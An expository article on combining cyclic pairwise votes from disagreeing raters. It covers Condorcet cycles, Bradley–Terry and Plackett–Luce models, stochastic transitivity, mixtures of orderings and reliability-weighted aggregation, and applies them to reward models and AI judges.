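# Combining cyclic pairwise votes from raters who disagree, using mixtures of hidden orderings

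## Pairwise votes, hidden orderings and majority cycles

A pairwise comparison is a judgement between two items, such as which of two essays deserves the higher mark or which of two chatbot answers helps more. Psychologists took up the method in the 1920s, partly because people often find it easier to compare two things than to grade one on its own. Enough of these judgements will usually yield a ranking. But sometimes a majority puts A above B, a majority puts B above C, and a majority puts C above A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

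There are two common explanations for such a cycle. One is that all the raters share a single hidden ordering and the cycle comes from noise in their answers. The other is that the raters hold several different orderings, each of them consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are added together. (A rater may be a person or an AI judge. An ordering is a complete ranking without ties, so ABC means A first, B second and C third.) Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) describe this contrast in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging paper by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010). In a mixture of orderings, they write, the preferences vary and the answers are free of error, whereas a single-ordering model combines a fixed preference with noisy answers.

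### From votes to pairwise shares

In the usual design, a rater sees two items and must pick one, so a vote from a rater with no preference looks the same as a vote from one with a strong preference. For each pair, the analyst calculates the pairwise share p(A,B), the fraction of votes that favour A over B. Because the choice is forced, p(A,B) + p(B,A) = 1. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three items and 1,225 for fifty. The resulting table has one number per pair and does not record who cast which vote.

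A language model can also serve as a rater, and it can answer the same question many times with different results. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair from sets of 50 items. They used four wordings of each question and showed each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on the wording or on which option comes first. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, read the probability that a model assigns to each of the two permitted answers instead of sampling answers repeatedly. This gives p(A,B) directly, although the value still depends on the format of the question and the model's sampling settings.

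AI developers use such votes to train models and to rank them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the training method in three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference votes and fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. The reward model scores each response, and its training widens the gap between the scores of the winning and losing responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the votes may come from annotators, expert raters or other AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Leaderboards similarly rank AI systems by scores fitted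 to many votes, each cast by a judge comparing answers from two systems.

### Three consistent groups and a cycle

Suppose that 45% of raters hold the ordering ABC, 30% hold BCA and 25% hold CAB, and that every rater always answers according to their own ordering.

| Ordering | Weight | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 45% | yes | yes | no |
| BCA | 30% | no | yes | yes |
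| CAB | 25% | yes | no | yes |
| Pooled share | | 70% | 75% | 55% |

The shares follow by adding up each column:

p(A,B) = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70

p(B,C) = 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75

p(C,A) = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55

So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the pooled majorities don't form one because a different coalition makes up each majority. Raters with the orderings ABC and CAB prefer A to B, those with ABC and BCA prefer B to C, and those with BCA and CAB prefer C to A. Each ordering belongs to exactly two of the three coalitions, so the three majority shares add up to 2, the most that the triangle inequality allows for any mixture of orderings.

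This is called Condorcet's paradox, after the French mathematician who formalised it in 1785. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections. In the textbook version, the three groups are equal in size and each majority is two thirds.

One person's repeated choices can also form a majority cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each in 20 of 30 choices. He starts to doubt her rationality, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day and changes with the building she teaches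 in.

Kenneth May (1954) applied the problem to individual choice in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. He combined observed circular preferences with a theory that predicts them whenever people judge by numerous criteria, and concluded that utility theory cannot describe, even approximately, what individuals prefer in many economic situations. *Risky decision making*, a later study of choices between gambles, cites May for the possibility that a mixture of true preferences underlies choices that look intransitive. Whether a mixture of orderings can explain a person's choices depends on how she combines the criteria. If she applies one criterion at a time, as the adviser does, her choices produce shares such as two thirds, and a mixture describes them exactly. But if she consults all the criteria at every choice and follows the majority of them, she can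 prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time, which no mixture of orderings can produce.

### One score per item

The standard model for pairwise votes leaves no room for cycles. Each item gets a positive strength s, and

p(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Take logarithms, call θ = log s the item's score, and the same model reads

log [p(A,B) / p(B,A)] = θ(A) − θ(B).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the original model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A beats B with probability 4/6 ≈ 0.67, B beats C with probability 2/3 ≈ 0.67, and A beats C with probability 4/5 = 0.80. The odds are 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. They multiply along the chain, so any two of these probabilities determine the third.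 The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

In the running example, multiplying odds of 7 to 3 for A over B by odds of 3 to 1 for B over C gives odds of 7 to 1 for A over C. That implies a share of 0.875 for A, but the raters gave A a share of 0.45 against C.

No choice of scores repairs this, and the fitted model shows little sign of the problem. With the number of votes on each pair fixed, the fitted scores in a Bradley–Terry model depend only on each item's number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues point out that reversing three votes, one each for A over B, B over C and C over A, leaves every item's wins unchanged. The fitted scores are therefore the same whichever way a circle of votes runs. If each pair in the running example receives the same number of votes, the best-fitting model gives A over B a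 share of about 0.53, B over C 0.58, and A over C 0.62. These shares look like a mild, orderly preference for A, although most votes between A and C favour C.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of three or more items. It uses a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959: the probability of choosing an item from a set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. A ranking is built by choosing the first item this way, removing it, choosing the second from the items that remain, and so on. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the ordering ABC has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The three orderings that place A above B are ABC, ACB and CAB, with probabilities 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21. These add up to 2/3, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, 4/(4 + 2).

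A simpler summary, which needs no model, is the Borda score, an item's average pairwise share against all the other items. In the running example A scores (0.70 + 0.45)/2 = 0.575, B scores (0.30 + 0.75)/2 = 0.525, and C scores (0.25 + 0.55)/2 = 0.40. Borda scores always give a ranking, sometimes with ties. Here the ranking is ABC, which puts C last even though a majority prefers it to A. Whether A should win because it has the highest score is a question about voting rules.

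### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Fixed preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. Votes come as fractions, so they need a probabilistic version of transitivity, and there are several.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if p(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A,C) ≥ 1/2.

*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires, under the same condition, that p(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

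Both must hold for every choice of three items. The weak form uses only the direction of each majority, so a share of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. Song and colleagues state that it holds exactly when the items can be given scores such that the majority's choice in each pair scores higher and tied items score equally. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) concludes that no reward model can capture a cyclic group preference, whatever formula connects rewards to votes, and that three labelers with different preferences are enough to create one.

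The running example breaks the weak form, and therefore the strong form, because 0.70 and 0.75 are both above one half but p(A,C) is only 0.45. With weights of 60% ABC, 20% BCA and 20% CAB, the cycle disappears, since p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.80 and p(A,C) is 0.60. The weak form now holds, but the strong form still fails because 0.60 is less than 0.80. Disagreement between groups can therefore be visible in the shares even when the majorities form a consistent ranking.

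Weak stochastic transitivity also doesn't guarantee that a mixture of orderings could produce the votes. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities agree with the ordering ABC. But if 90% of the orderings in a mixture put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% must do both and therefore put A above C, so no mixture can produce the 70%.

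### Two meanings of "random utility model"

Whether a cycle rules out a "random utility model" depends on who is using the phrase.

In the narrow sense, each item has a fixed score, each choice adds independent, identically distributed noise to the scores, and the item with the higher total wins. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, list the two best-known cases: normal noise gives Thurstone's model from the 1920s, and noise from the Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) gives Bradley–Terry. Every narrow model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and for continuous noise the proof takes two lines:

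1. The difference between two noise terms has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, so p(i,j) = F(θ(i) − θ(j)), where F never decreases, equals 1/2 at zero and exceeds 1/2 at any positive gap.
2. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are at least 1/2, neither score gap is negative; the gap between A and C is their sum, hence at least as large as either, and so p(A,C) is at least as large as either share.

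Pairwise preferences can form a cycle when the noise is independent but not identically distributed. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with Efron's dice, four dice whose faces are 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 for A, six 3s for B, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 for C, and 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 for D. The rolls are independent, but the spread differs from die to die. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the noise is instead normal but correlated across items, weak stochastic transitivity still holds, because the item with the higher score wins more than half the time, but strong stochastic transitivity can fail.

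In the broad sense, a random utility model is any probability distribution over orderings. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion to the paper with the adviser story, sets out the equivalence between such distributions and random utilities. The items' utilities can have any joint distribution in which ties have probability zero. Each draw of the utilities sorts the items into an ordering, so the distribution of utilities induces a distribution of orderings. Conversely, any distribution of orderings arises in this way, since each item can be given a utility that matches its place. Block and Marschak proved the result in 1960. For the running example, let the utilities of A, B and C be (3, 2, 1) with probability 0.45, (1, 3, 2) with probability 0.30 and (2, 1, 3) with probability 0.25. This is a random utility model in the broad sense,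 and it has a majority cycle.

So the broad sense does not imply even the weak form of stochastic transitivity. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) examined 26 subjects from two earlier choice experiments and found four whose choices violated weak stochastic transitivity but were consistent with a random utility model.

Researchers who study AI preferences do not always specify which definition of "random utility model" they are using. Chawla and colleagues reserve the term for models with independent, identically distributed noise, and state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Their data are inconsistent with random utility models in this narrow sense. They then explain the same data with a mixture of orderings, which is a random utility model under Block and Marschak's broader definition. A reader who applies the broader definition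 throughout their paper will wrongly think that they have refuted their own proposal.

### The mixture formula

Let there be K groups with weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1, and let p_k(i,j) be the share that group k gives to item i over item j. The pooled share is the weighted average of the groups' shares:

p(i,j) = w₁ p₁(i,j) + w₂ p₂(i,j) + … + w_K p_K(i,j).

If each group follows its ordering without error, every p_k(i,j) is 0 or 1, and the pooled share is the total weight of the orderings that place i above j. The table in the running example lists these sums.

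Suppose also that every rater in the example gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the pair. Then p(A,B) becomes 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66, and the other two shares become 0.70 and 0.54. The cycle is weaker but remains, because uniform errors at any rate below 50% move each share towards one half without reaching it.

Bradley–Terry noise within the groups behaves differently, because it makes raters much less reliable on neighbouring items than on distant ones. If each group's first, second and third items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the pooled shares are p(A,B) = 0.55, p(B,C) = 0.58 and p(C,A) = 0.46, and there is no cycle. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, the shares are 0.67, 0.72 and 0.53, and the cycle returns. The same three orderings with the same weights can therefore produce a cycle or not, depending on how large the gaps between scores are within each group.

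The formula averages probabilities. Averaging the groups' scores instead would give one score per item, and so a Bradley–Terry model, which cannot produce cycles. In the example just given, the averaged scores always rank the items ABC.

A weight of 0.45 on ABC may mean that 45% of raters always hold that ordering, or that every rater holds it 45% of the time. Pooled shares cannot distinguish the two. Ok and Tserenjigmid think the difference matters a good deal in judging whether the behaviour is rational. They regard a population split between republicans and socialists as ordinary, but a single politician who tosses a coin to decide which side to speak for seems inconsistent to them, even though a random utility model fits both cases. For language models the second reading is often the natural one, since a single model supplied all the votes. "Group" below therefore means one component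 of a mixture, an ordering or a set of scores together with its weight, and it need not correspond to any set of people.

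## Which differences between raters break a single shared ordering

Raters can differ in many ways without producing a cycle. Some are careless, some feel strongly, and some see only the hard comparisons. The table groups these differences by how they can affect the pooled shares.

| What differs | Strong stochastic transitivity | Weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or strength of preference; one ordering, and the same raters judge every pair | holds | holds |
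| Noise by item or by pair, or different raters on different pairs; one ordering | can fail | holds, except for some kinds of skewed noise |
| The ordering itself | can fail | can fail, so cycles are possible |

The table is much less reliable for inferring causes from shares than for predicting shares from causes. If 70% of raters hold the ordering ABC and 30% hold its reverse, CBA, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a share of 0.70. The strong form holds, and the shares are identical to those of a population that agrees on ABC and makes errors 30% of the time.

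### One ordering, different accuracy

Suppose that some ordering exists which no rater leans against. Whenever it places one item above another, every rater r gives the higher item a share p_r of at least one half. Raters may differ in how often they err and in how strongly they feel, but each rater's own shares satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do for a Bradley–Terry rater. Suppose also that the same raters, with the same weights, judge every pair. Then the pooled shares satisfy the strong form too:

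1. Let the pooled shares p(A,B) and p(B,C) both be at least 1/2. If the shared ordering places A above B, then p_r(A,B) ≥ 1/2 for every rater. If it places B above A, then p_r(A,B) ≤ 1/2 for every rater, and the average can reach 1/2 only if every rater is exactly at 1/2. Either way, p_r(A,B) ≥ 1/2 for every rater, and the same argument gives p_r(B,C) ≥ 1/2.
2. Each rater satisfies the strong form, so p_r(A,C) ≥ p_r(A,B) and p_r(A,C) ≥ p_r(B,C).
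3. Averaging these inequalities over the raters gives p(A,C) ≥ p(A,B) and p(A,C) ≥ p(B,C).

The proof works because the strong form is a list of linear inequalities once the ordering is fixed, and averaging preserves linear inequalities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) represents each ordering by a convex region of permitted shares, and the strong form allows any point in any of these regions. An average of points from one region stays inside it, but an average of points from different regions may fall outside all of them, so averaging over raters who disagree about the ordering can break the strong form even when each rater satisfies it.

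Bradley–Terry fails more easily than the strong form. Suppose half the raters follow a Bradley–Terry model with score gaps of 3 between neighbouring items, and the other half toss a coin. The pooled shares are 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.75 for A over C, but Bradley–Terry predicts 0.88 for the third share given the first two. Mixed reliability alone can therefore cause a poor Bradley–Terry fit, so a poor fit is only weak evidence that the raters have several orderings.

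Borda and Bradley–Terry scores can still recover the shared ordering under strong stochastic transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) defines this to mean that if the ordering places i above j, then i wins at least as large a share of votes as j against every other item. A higher item therefore never has a lower Borda score. With equal numbers of votes on every pair, Bradley–Terry scores rank the items by their wins, so they also recover the shared ordering if there are enough votes.

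### Estimating each rater's reliability

Weighting raters by reliability can still save votes and correct the scores. The usual way is to give each rater r a number γ_r that multiplies the score gaps:

p_r(i,j) = F(γ_r (θ(i) − θ(j))),

where F is the logistic curve for Bradley–Terry and the normal curve for Thurstone's model. A rater with a large γ detects small differences, and a rater with γ = 0 guesses.

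Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, fit this model by alternating between small steps that improve the scores and small steps that improve the reliabilities. Fitting either set with the other held fixed is a convex problem, but fitting both together is not. They start every rater's reliability γ at 1, which assumes that most raters are trustworthy. This matters because flipping the sign of every score and every γ reverses the ranking without changing the fit.

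In one simulation, three accurate raters and six poor ones judged 20 items, with few votes from each. Rankings from plain Bradley–Terry had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 with the truth, against 0.88 for the reliability model. When a third of the raters voted in reverse, the figures were 0.36 and 0.85. When all raters were equally accurate, the reliability model's extra parameters didn't help: Bradley–Terry scored 0.82 and the reliability model 0.81.

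The gains on real votes were smaller. Jin and colleagues asked 199 online workers which of two countries had more people, with pairs drawn from 15 countries. Bradley–Terry misordered 13 of the 105 pairs, CrowdBT 12 and the reliability model 11. CrowdBT is an older method that models each worker as flipping a fixed fraction of answers. On 12,728 judgements of reading difficulty, the correlations were 0.35 for Bradley–Terry, 0.37 for CrowdBT and 0.38 for the reliability model. These are each method's best results over several tuning settings, and choosing the best setting required knowing the right answers.

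Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, apply the same formula to AI judges. They prefer it to a flipping model because they think AI judges rarely answer backwards but differ in how fine a difference they can detect. They prove that unlimited votes would determine the scores and reliabilities, up to a shift and a common scale, provided that at least two items differ in score. They also simulated pooling unequal judges as if they were equal. The 95% confidence intervals for the scores covered the true values too rarely, and coverage got worse as votes accumulated because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. Every judge in these simulations was equally likely to see every pair, so by the proof above the pooled ranking would still be right in the long run, despite the errors in the scores and their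 intervals.

Xu and colleagues used ten AI judges to rank 20 early models on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Weighting the judges by reliability raised the rank correlation with a human-vote ranking from 0.9699 to 0.9955 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But GPT-4 scored 0.728, barely above Claude-v1's 0.725, and their intervals overlapped almost completely.

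These models cannot represent a rater who disagrees about the ordering. If most raters hold ABC and one consistently holds CBA, the method of Jin and colleagues gives that rater a negative γ, labels them adversarial and counts their votes in reverse. Xu and colleagues require γ to be positive, so the same rater would get a γ near zero and have almost no influence. An estimate near zero may therefore mean that a rater is guessing or that they reliably apply a different standard.

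### Noise that depends on the item or the pair

Accuracy can also vary with the items. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. C's noise might be larger because it is an answer on a subject that raters find hard to judge. A beats B with probability 0.92, B beats C with probability 0.63, and A beats C with probability 0.74. The strong form fails because 0.74 is below 0.92. The weak form still holds, as it does for any normal noise.

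Skewed noise removes that guarantee, as with Efron's dice. Makhijani and Ugander report the limits that Trybula derived in 1965 for such cycles. With three items and independent noise, the smallest share in the cycle cannot exceed (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. With four items the limit is 2/3, and for longer cycles it approaches 3/4. A mixture of orderings can slightly exceed the three-item limit, because three equal groups can give a share of 2/3 for every pair in the cycle.

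Difficulty can belong to the pair rather than the item. Si's example is a newly hired professor buying a laptop, who finds it easy to choose between two machines that differ only in colour and hard to choose between brands with different operating systems, speeds and storage. Si writes the choice probability as

p(i,j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / c(i,j)),

where u is an item's utility and c is the difficulty of comparing the pair. If c can take any positive values, only the weak form is guaranteed. If c behaves like a distance, so that the difficulty of comparing A with C is at most the sum of the difficulties of the other two pairs, an intermediate condition called moderate stochastic transitivity holds. It requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

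Assigning different raters to different pairs can produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone holds the ordering ABC, but careful raters with a 10% error rate judge A against B and B against C, while careless raters with a 40% error rate judge A against C. The shares are then 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60. The weak form still holds, ties aside, because the majority on each pair agrees with the shared ordering. But the three shares round the circle, 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.40, add up to 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2 for any mixture of orderings. Si uses the same three numbers as an example of a pair that is hard to compare. The shares alone don't show whether a pair is hard to compare or was judged by careless raters, so it helps to record who judged each pair and to assign raters to pairs at random.

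When the strong form fails, counting wins can give the wrong ranking however many votes there are, even if all raters agree on the ordering. Zhang and Chen (2025) simulate such a case in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*. They divide the items into an upper and a lower half. The better item wins about 80% of comparisons within a half but only about 70% between halves. With 100 items and equal votes on each pair, the worst item in the upper half has an expected total of 0.2 × 49 + 0.7 × 50 = 44.8 wins, counting one vote per pair. The best item in the lower half has 0.8 × 49 + 0.3 × 50 = 54.2. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the lower-half item above the upper-half item.

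Zhang and Chen instead use a maximum-score method, which looks for the ordering that agrees with the most votes and ignores how lopsided each pair is. It assumes that every rater leans towards one shared ordering on every pair, by any amount. There are n! orderings to search, so they start from a smoothed version of the problem and then try rearranging three neighbouring items at a time.

In the simulation with two halves, the maximum-score method put 1.7% of pairs in the wrong order, against 8.7% for Bradley–Terry. When the votes came from a Bradley–Terry model, the maximum-score method's error was 6.5% and Bradley–Terry's was 3.8%. A third simulation drew each rater's accuracy at random between 55% and 95%, and the errors were 2.3% for the maximum-score method and 6.4% for Bradley–Terry. Average accuracy in that design is 75% on every pair, so the pooled shares satisfy the strong form.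 The maximum-score method's advantage there therefore more likely comes from using a limited number of votes efficiently than from a failure of the strong form, which is Zhang and Chen's explanation.

They also applied the method to 5,000 people's rankings of types of sushi. Of the people who ranked both toro and chu-toro (two cuts of fatty tuna), 49% preferred toro. The method assumes that all of them lean the same way, which is hard to believe. The output can still be read as the ordering that agrees with most of the votes, but not as an ordering that all the raters share.

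### How few groups can make a cycle

Two groups with different orderings are enough to break the strong form. If 60% of raters hold ABC and 40% hold CAB, everyone prefers A to B, but only 60% prefer B to C, and the same 60% prefer A to C. In data from a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, KitKat beats M&M's with a share of 0.84, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with 0.58, and KitKat beats Fruit Snacks with only 0.61. This could be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, or because people hold a mixture of four orderings, in which 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks third, and most of the others put Fruit Snacks first.

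If each group of raters follows its ordering without error, two groups cannot produce a cycle. When one group is larger, it wins every pair, so the pooled majorities repeat its ordering. When the groups are equal in size, every pair is either unanimous or tied. Three groups can produce a cycle, for example with the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB. Only the BCA group prefers B to A, so A beats B exactly when that group has less than half the weight. Likewise, B beats C exactly when the CAB group has less than half, and C beats A exactly when the ABC group does. The three groups therefore form a cycle whenever each has less than half the weight, as in the running example with 45%, 30% and 25%.

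Pooling the votes of two equal-sized Bradley–Terry groups never produces a cycle, whatever the groups' scores. Let g₁(A,B) and g₂(A,B) be A's score minus B's in each group, and let F be the logistic function, which converts a score gap into the probability of preferring A. The share of pooled votes that prefer A to B exceeds one half when F(g₁) + F(g₂) > 1. Since 1 − F(g₂) = F(−g₂) and F is increasing, this happens exactly when g₁(A,B) + g₂(A,B) > 0. A cycle would need this sum to be positive for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. But within each group, the three gaps add up to zero, so the three sums cannot all be positive. The same proof covers Thurstone's model.

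With unequal groups the argument breaks down. Let 40% of raters rank ABC with gaps of 3 per step and 60% rank CBA with gaps of 1 per step:

p(A,B) = 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.54

p(B,C) = 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.54

p(C,A) = 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.53

So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The smaller group wins on neighbouring items because it is nearly unanimous, while the larger group gives its favourite only 73%. On the distant pair, the larger group wins because its share rises to 88%, while the smaller group's share can barely rise. A fitted model with two groups can therefore reproduce a cycle without any of the three orderings in Condorcet's example standing out.

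Other kinds of noise allow a cycle even when the two groups are equal in size. In one of Si's examples, one person prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.4 and C to A with 0.9, while another has probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Each person satisfies the weak form, with the orderings CAB and BCA, but their averages are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.90, which form a cycle. Both people break the strong form, but a cycle can also arise when both groups satisfy it. Suppose one group favours A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.60 each, and an equal group favours C over B and B over A with 0.55 each and C over A with 0.70. The pooled shares are then 0.525 for A over B, 0.525 for B over C and 0.55 for C over A.

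### Every pattern of majorities is possible

With enough groups of raters, each with its own consistent ordering, the majorities can favor any choice of winner in each pair. David McGarvey proved this in 1953 for any number of items, using a construction with two raters for each pair. If x is to beat y, one rater ranks x first, y second and the other items after them in some order. The second rater ranks the other items first, in the reverse order, and then x and y. Both prefer x to y, and their votes cancel on every other pair. For the cycle among A, B and C, the construction gives two raters each with ABC, BCA and CAB, the same three orderings as in Condorcet's example.

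The margins can be tiny, however. The construction uses n(n − 1) raters for n items, and each winner leads by two votes. For 50 items, that means 2,450 raters and winning shares of about 0.5004. McGarvey's theorem therefore covers only which item wins each pair. The sizes of the shares can still rule out a mixture, for example when they violate the triangle inequality.

### Conditions that exclude cycles

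If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with more than half the raters, then some raters must hold each of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB. The majority that prefers A to B and the majority that prefers B to C must overlap, and any rater in both holds ABC. The same reasoning applied to the other two pairs of majorities gives BCA and CAB. Across these three orderings, each item takes first, second and third place once.

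So if the raters all agree that a particular one of the three items is never first, never second or never third, there can be no cycle. Amartya Sen published this condition, called value restriction, in 1966. It must hold for every set of three items, but the excluded place can differ between sets. Checking sets of three is enough because, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves, any longer cycle without ties contains a cycle of three.

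Duncan Black's single-peaked preferences, from 1948, are the best-known special case. The items lie along a line, and each rater has an ideal point and likes items less the farther they are from it in either direction. If raters judge three chatbot answers only by length, some will want a short answer and some a long one, but nobody will rank the middle one last. Majorities then give a consistent ranking even though the raters disagree sharply. If raters also weigh differences in accuracy or tone, a single line no longer describes their preferences, and a consistent majority ranking is no longer guaranteed.

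These conditions apply to the orderings that raters act on when they vote, including any noise. In the example with 40% ABC and 60% CBA, both groups' orderings are single-peaked and B is always in the middle, yet the votes form a cycle. Bradley–Terry noise is equivalent to drawing a new ordering for each vote, and all six orderings sometimes come up.

### How often cycles occur

Theorists usually start from "impartial culture", in which each rater independently draws an ordering at random, with all orderings equally likely. With three items and three raters, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) form a cycle, and the figure rises to 8.8% as the number of raters grows. In a simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that instead drew the weights of the six orderings at random, about 6% of the mixtures had a cycle. Adding items has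 a larger effect than adding raters. In impartial-culture simulations with 25 raters, no item beat all the others in 8.4% of runs with three items, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, with n responses from a language model and at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) under impartial culture, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A similar bound holds when each labeler draws a ranking from a Plackett–Luce distribution whose strengths stay between two fixed positive limits. The paper concludes that reward models will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences.

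The theorem requires the number of responses to grow. In the Plackett–Luce case, its constants depend on the number of labelers, and increasing that number instead has the opposite effect. All the labelers draw from one distribution, whose true pairwise shares follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If the responses all differ in strength and their number stays fixed, the observed shares converge to the true shares as labelers are added, and the probability of a cycle falls to zero. With few labelers and many responses, the theorem describes cycles that arise by chance in a small panel. These cycles are a problem for anyone who wants to match the panel's own majorities, but they don't show that the wider population has cyclic preferences. In a mixture such as the running example, by contrast, the cycle becomes more certain with every rater added.

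Elections with many voters rarely contain cycles. One survey of 37 studies found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, although researchers are more likely to write up an election that has one. Systematic counts give lower rates. An analysis of 883 three-candidate contests from real ranked ballots, with 350 to 1,957 voters each, found cycles in 0.7%. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contained one cycle, for a Minneapolis city council seat in 2021. The margins within a cycle tend to be narrow. In a 2022 cycle among candidates for the Oakland school board, one candidate beat another by 11,370 votes to 11,322.

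Cycles are more common in small polls. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. This decline would be expected if many cycles in small polls were accidents of who happened to vote, though small and large polls may also differ in subject.

Makhijani and Ugander counted cyclic triples in several sets of pairwise data. Seven elections with 10 to 16 candidates had 29 among 1,757 possible triples, or 1.7%. Ratings of 100 jokes had 90 among 161,700. Matches between 35 characters in the video game *Super Street Fighter IV* had 476 among 6,545, or 7%. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic. The counts use raw majorities, so some of these cycles may be due to chance in nearly tied pairs.

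## Testing whether one shared ordering explains the votes

A majority cycle can arise by chance. Suppose A, B and C are exactly tied and each pair gets an odd number of votes. Each majority is then a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Collecting more votes does not lower this figure if the items are tied.

Chance cycles are also common when the items differ. In a Bradley–Terry model where A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.60, A beats C with probability 0.69. With one vote per pair, the probability of a cycle in either direction is

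0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31 + 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69 ≈ 0.22.

It falls to about 10% with 11 votes per pair and below 0.1% with 101. A count of cycles in raw votes therefore proves little by itself, because it depends heavily on how close the items are and how many votes each pair received.

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith nevertheless turned the count into a score for raters in 1940. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. So if item i wins s_i of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples among n items is

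T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triples and T_max is the largest number possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that T_max approaches a quarter of all triples as items are added. With many items, a rater who tosses a coin for every pair and a rater with the most circular preferences possible therefore both score close to zero.

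Repeating the whole set of comparisons separates these two raters, because the coin-tosser's cycles change from run to run and the other rater's do not. Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring agreement between runs as well as cycles within them, because a judge who draws a fresh random ordering for each run would never show a cycle within a run, yet the rankings from different runs would be unrelated. Such a judge is a mixture of orderings. In their experiments on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, a Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model's rankings agreed best between runs.

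### The sum of log-odds round a triple

The sizes of the shares carry more information than the directions of the majorities. For any three items, add up the log-odds in a circle:

log [p(A,B)/p(B,A)] + log [p(B,C)/p(C,B)] + log [p(C,A)/p(A,C)].

Under Bradley–Terry, each term is a difference between two scores, so the scores cancel and the sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triple, one score per item reproduces all the comparisons, a result used in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024). In the running example, the sum is 0.85 + 1.10 + 0.20 = 2.15.

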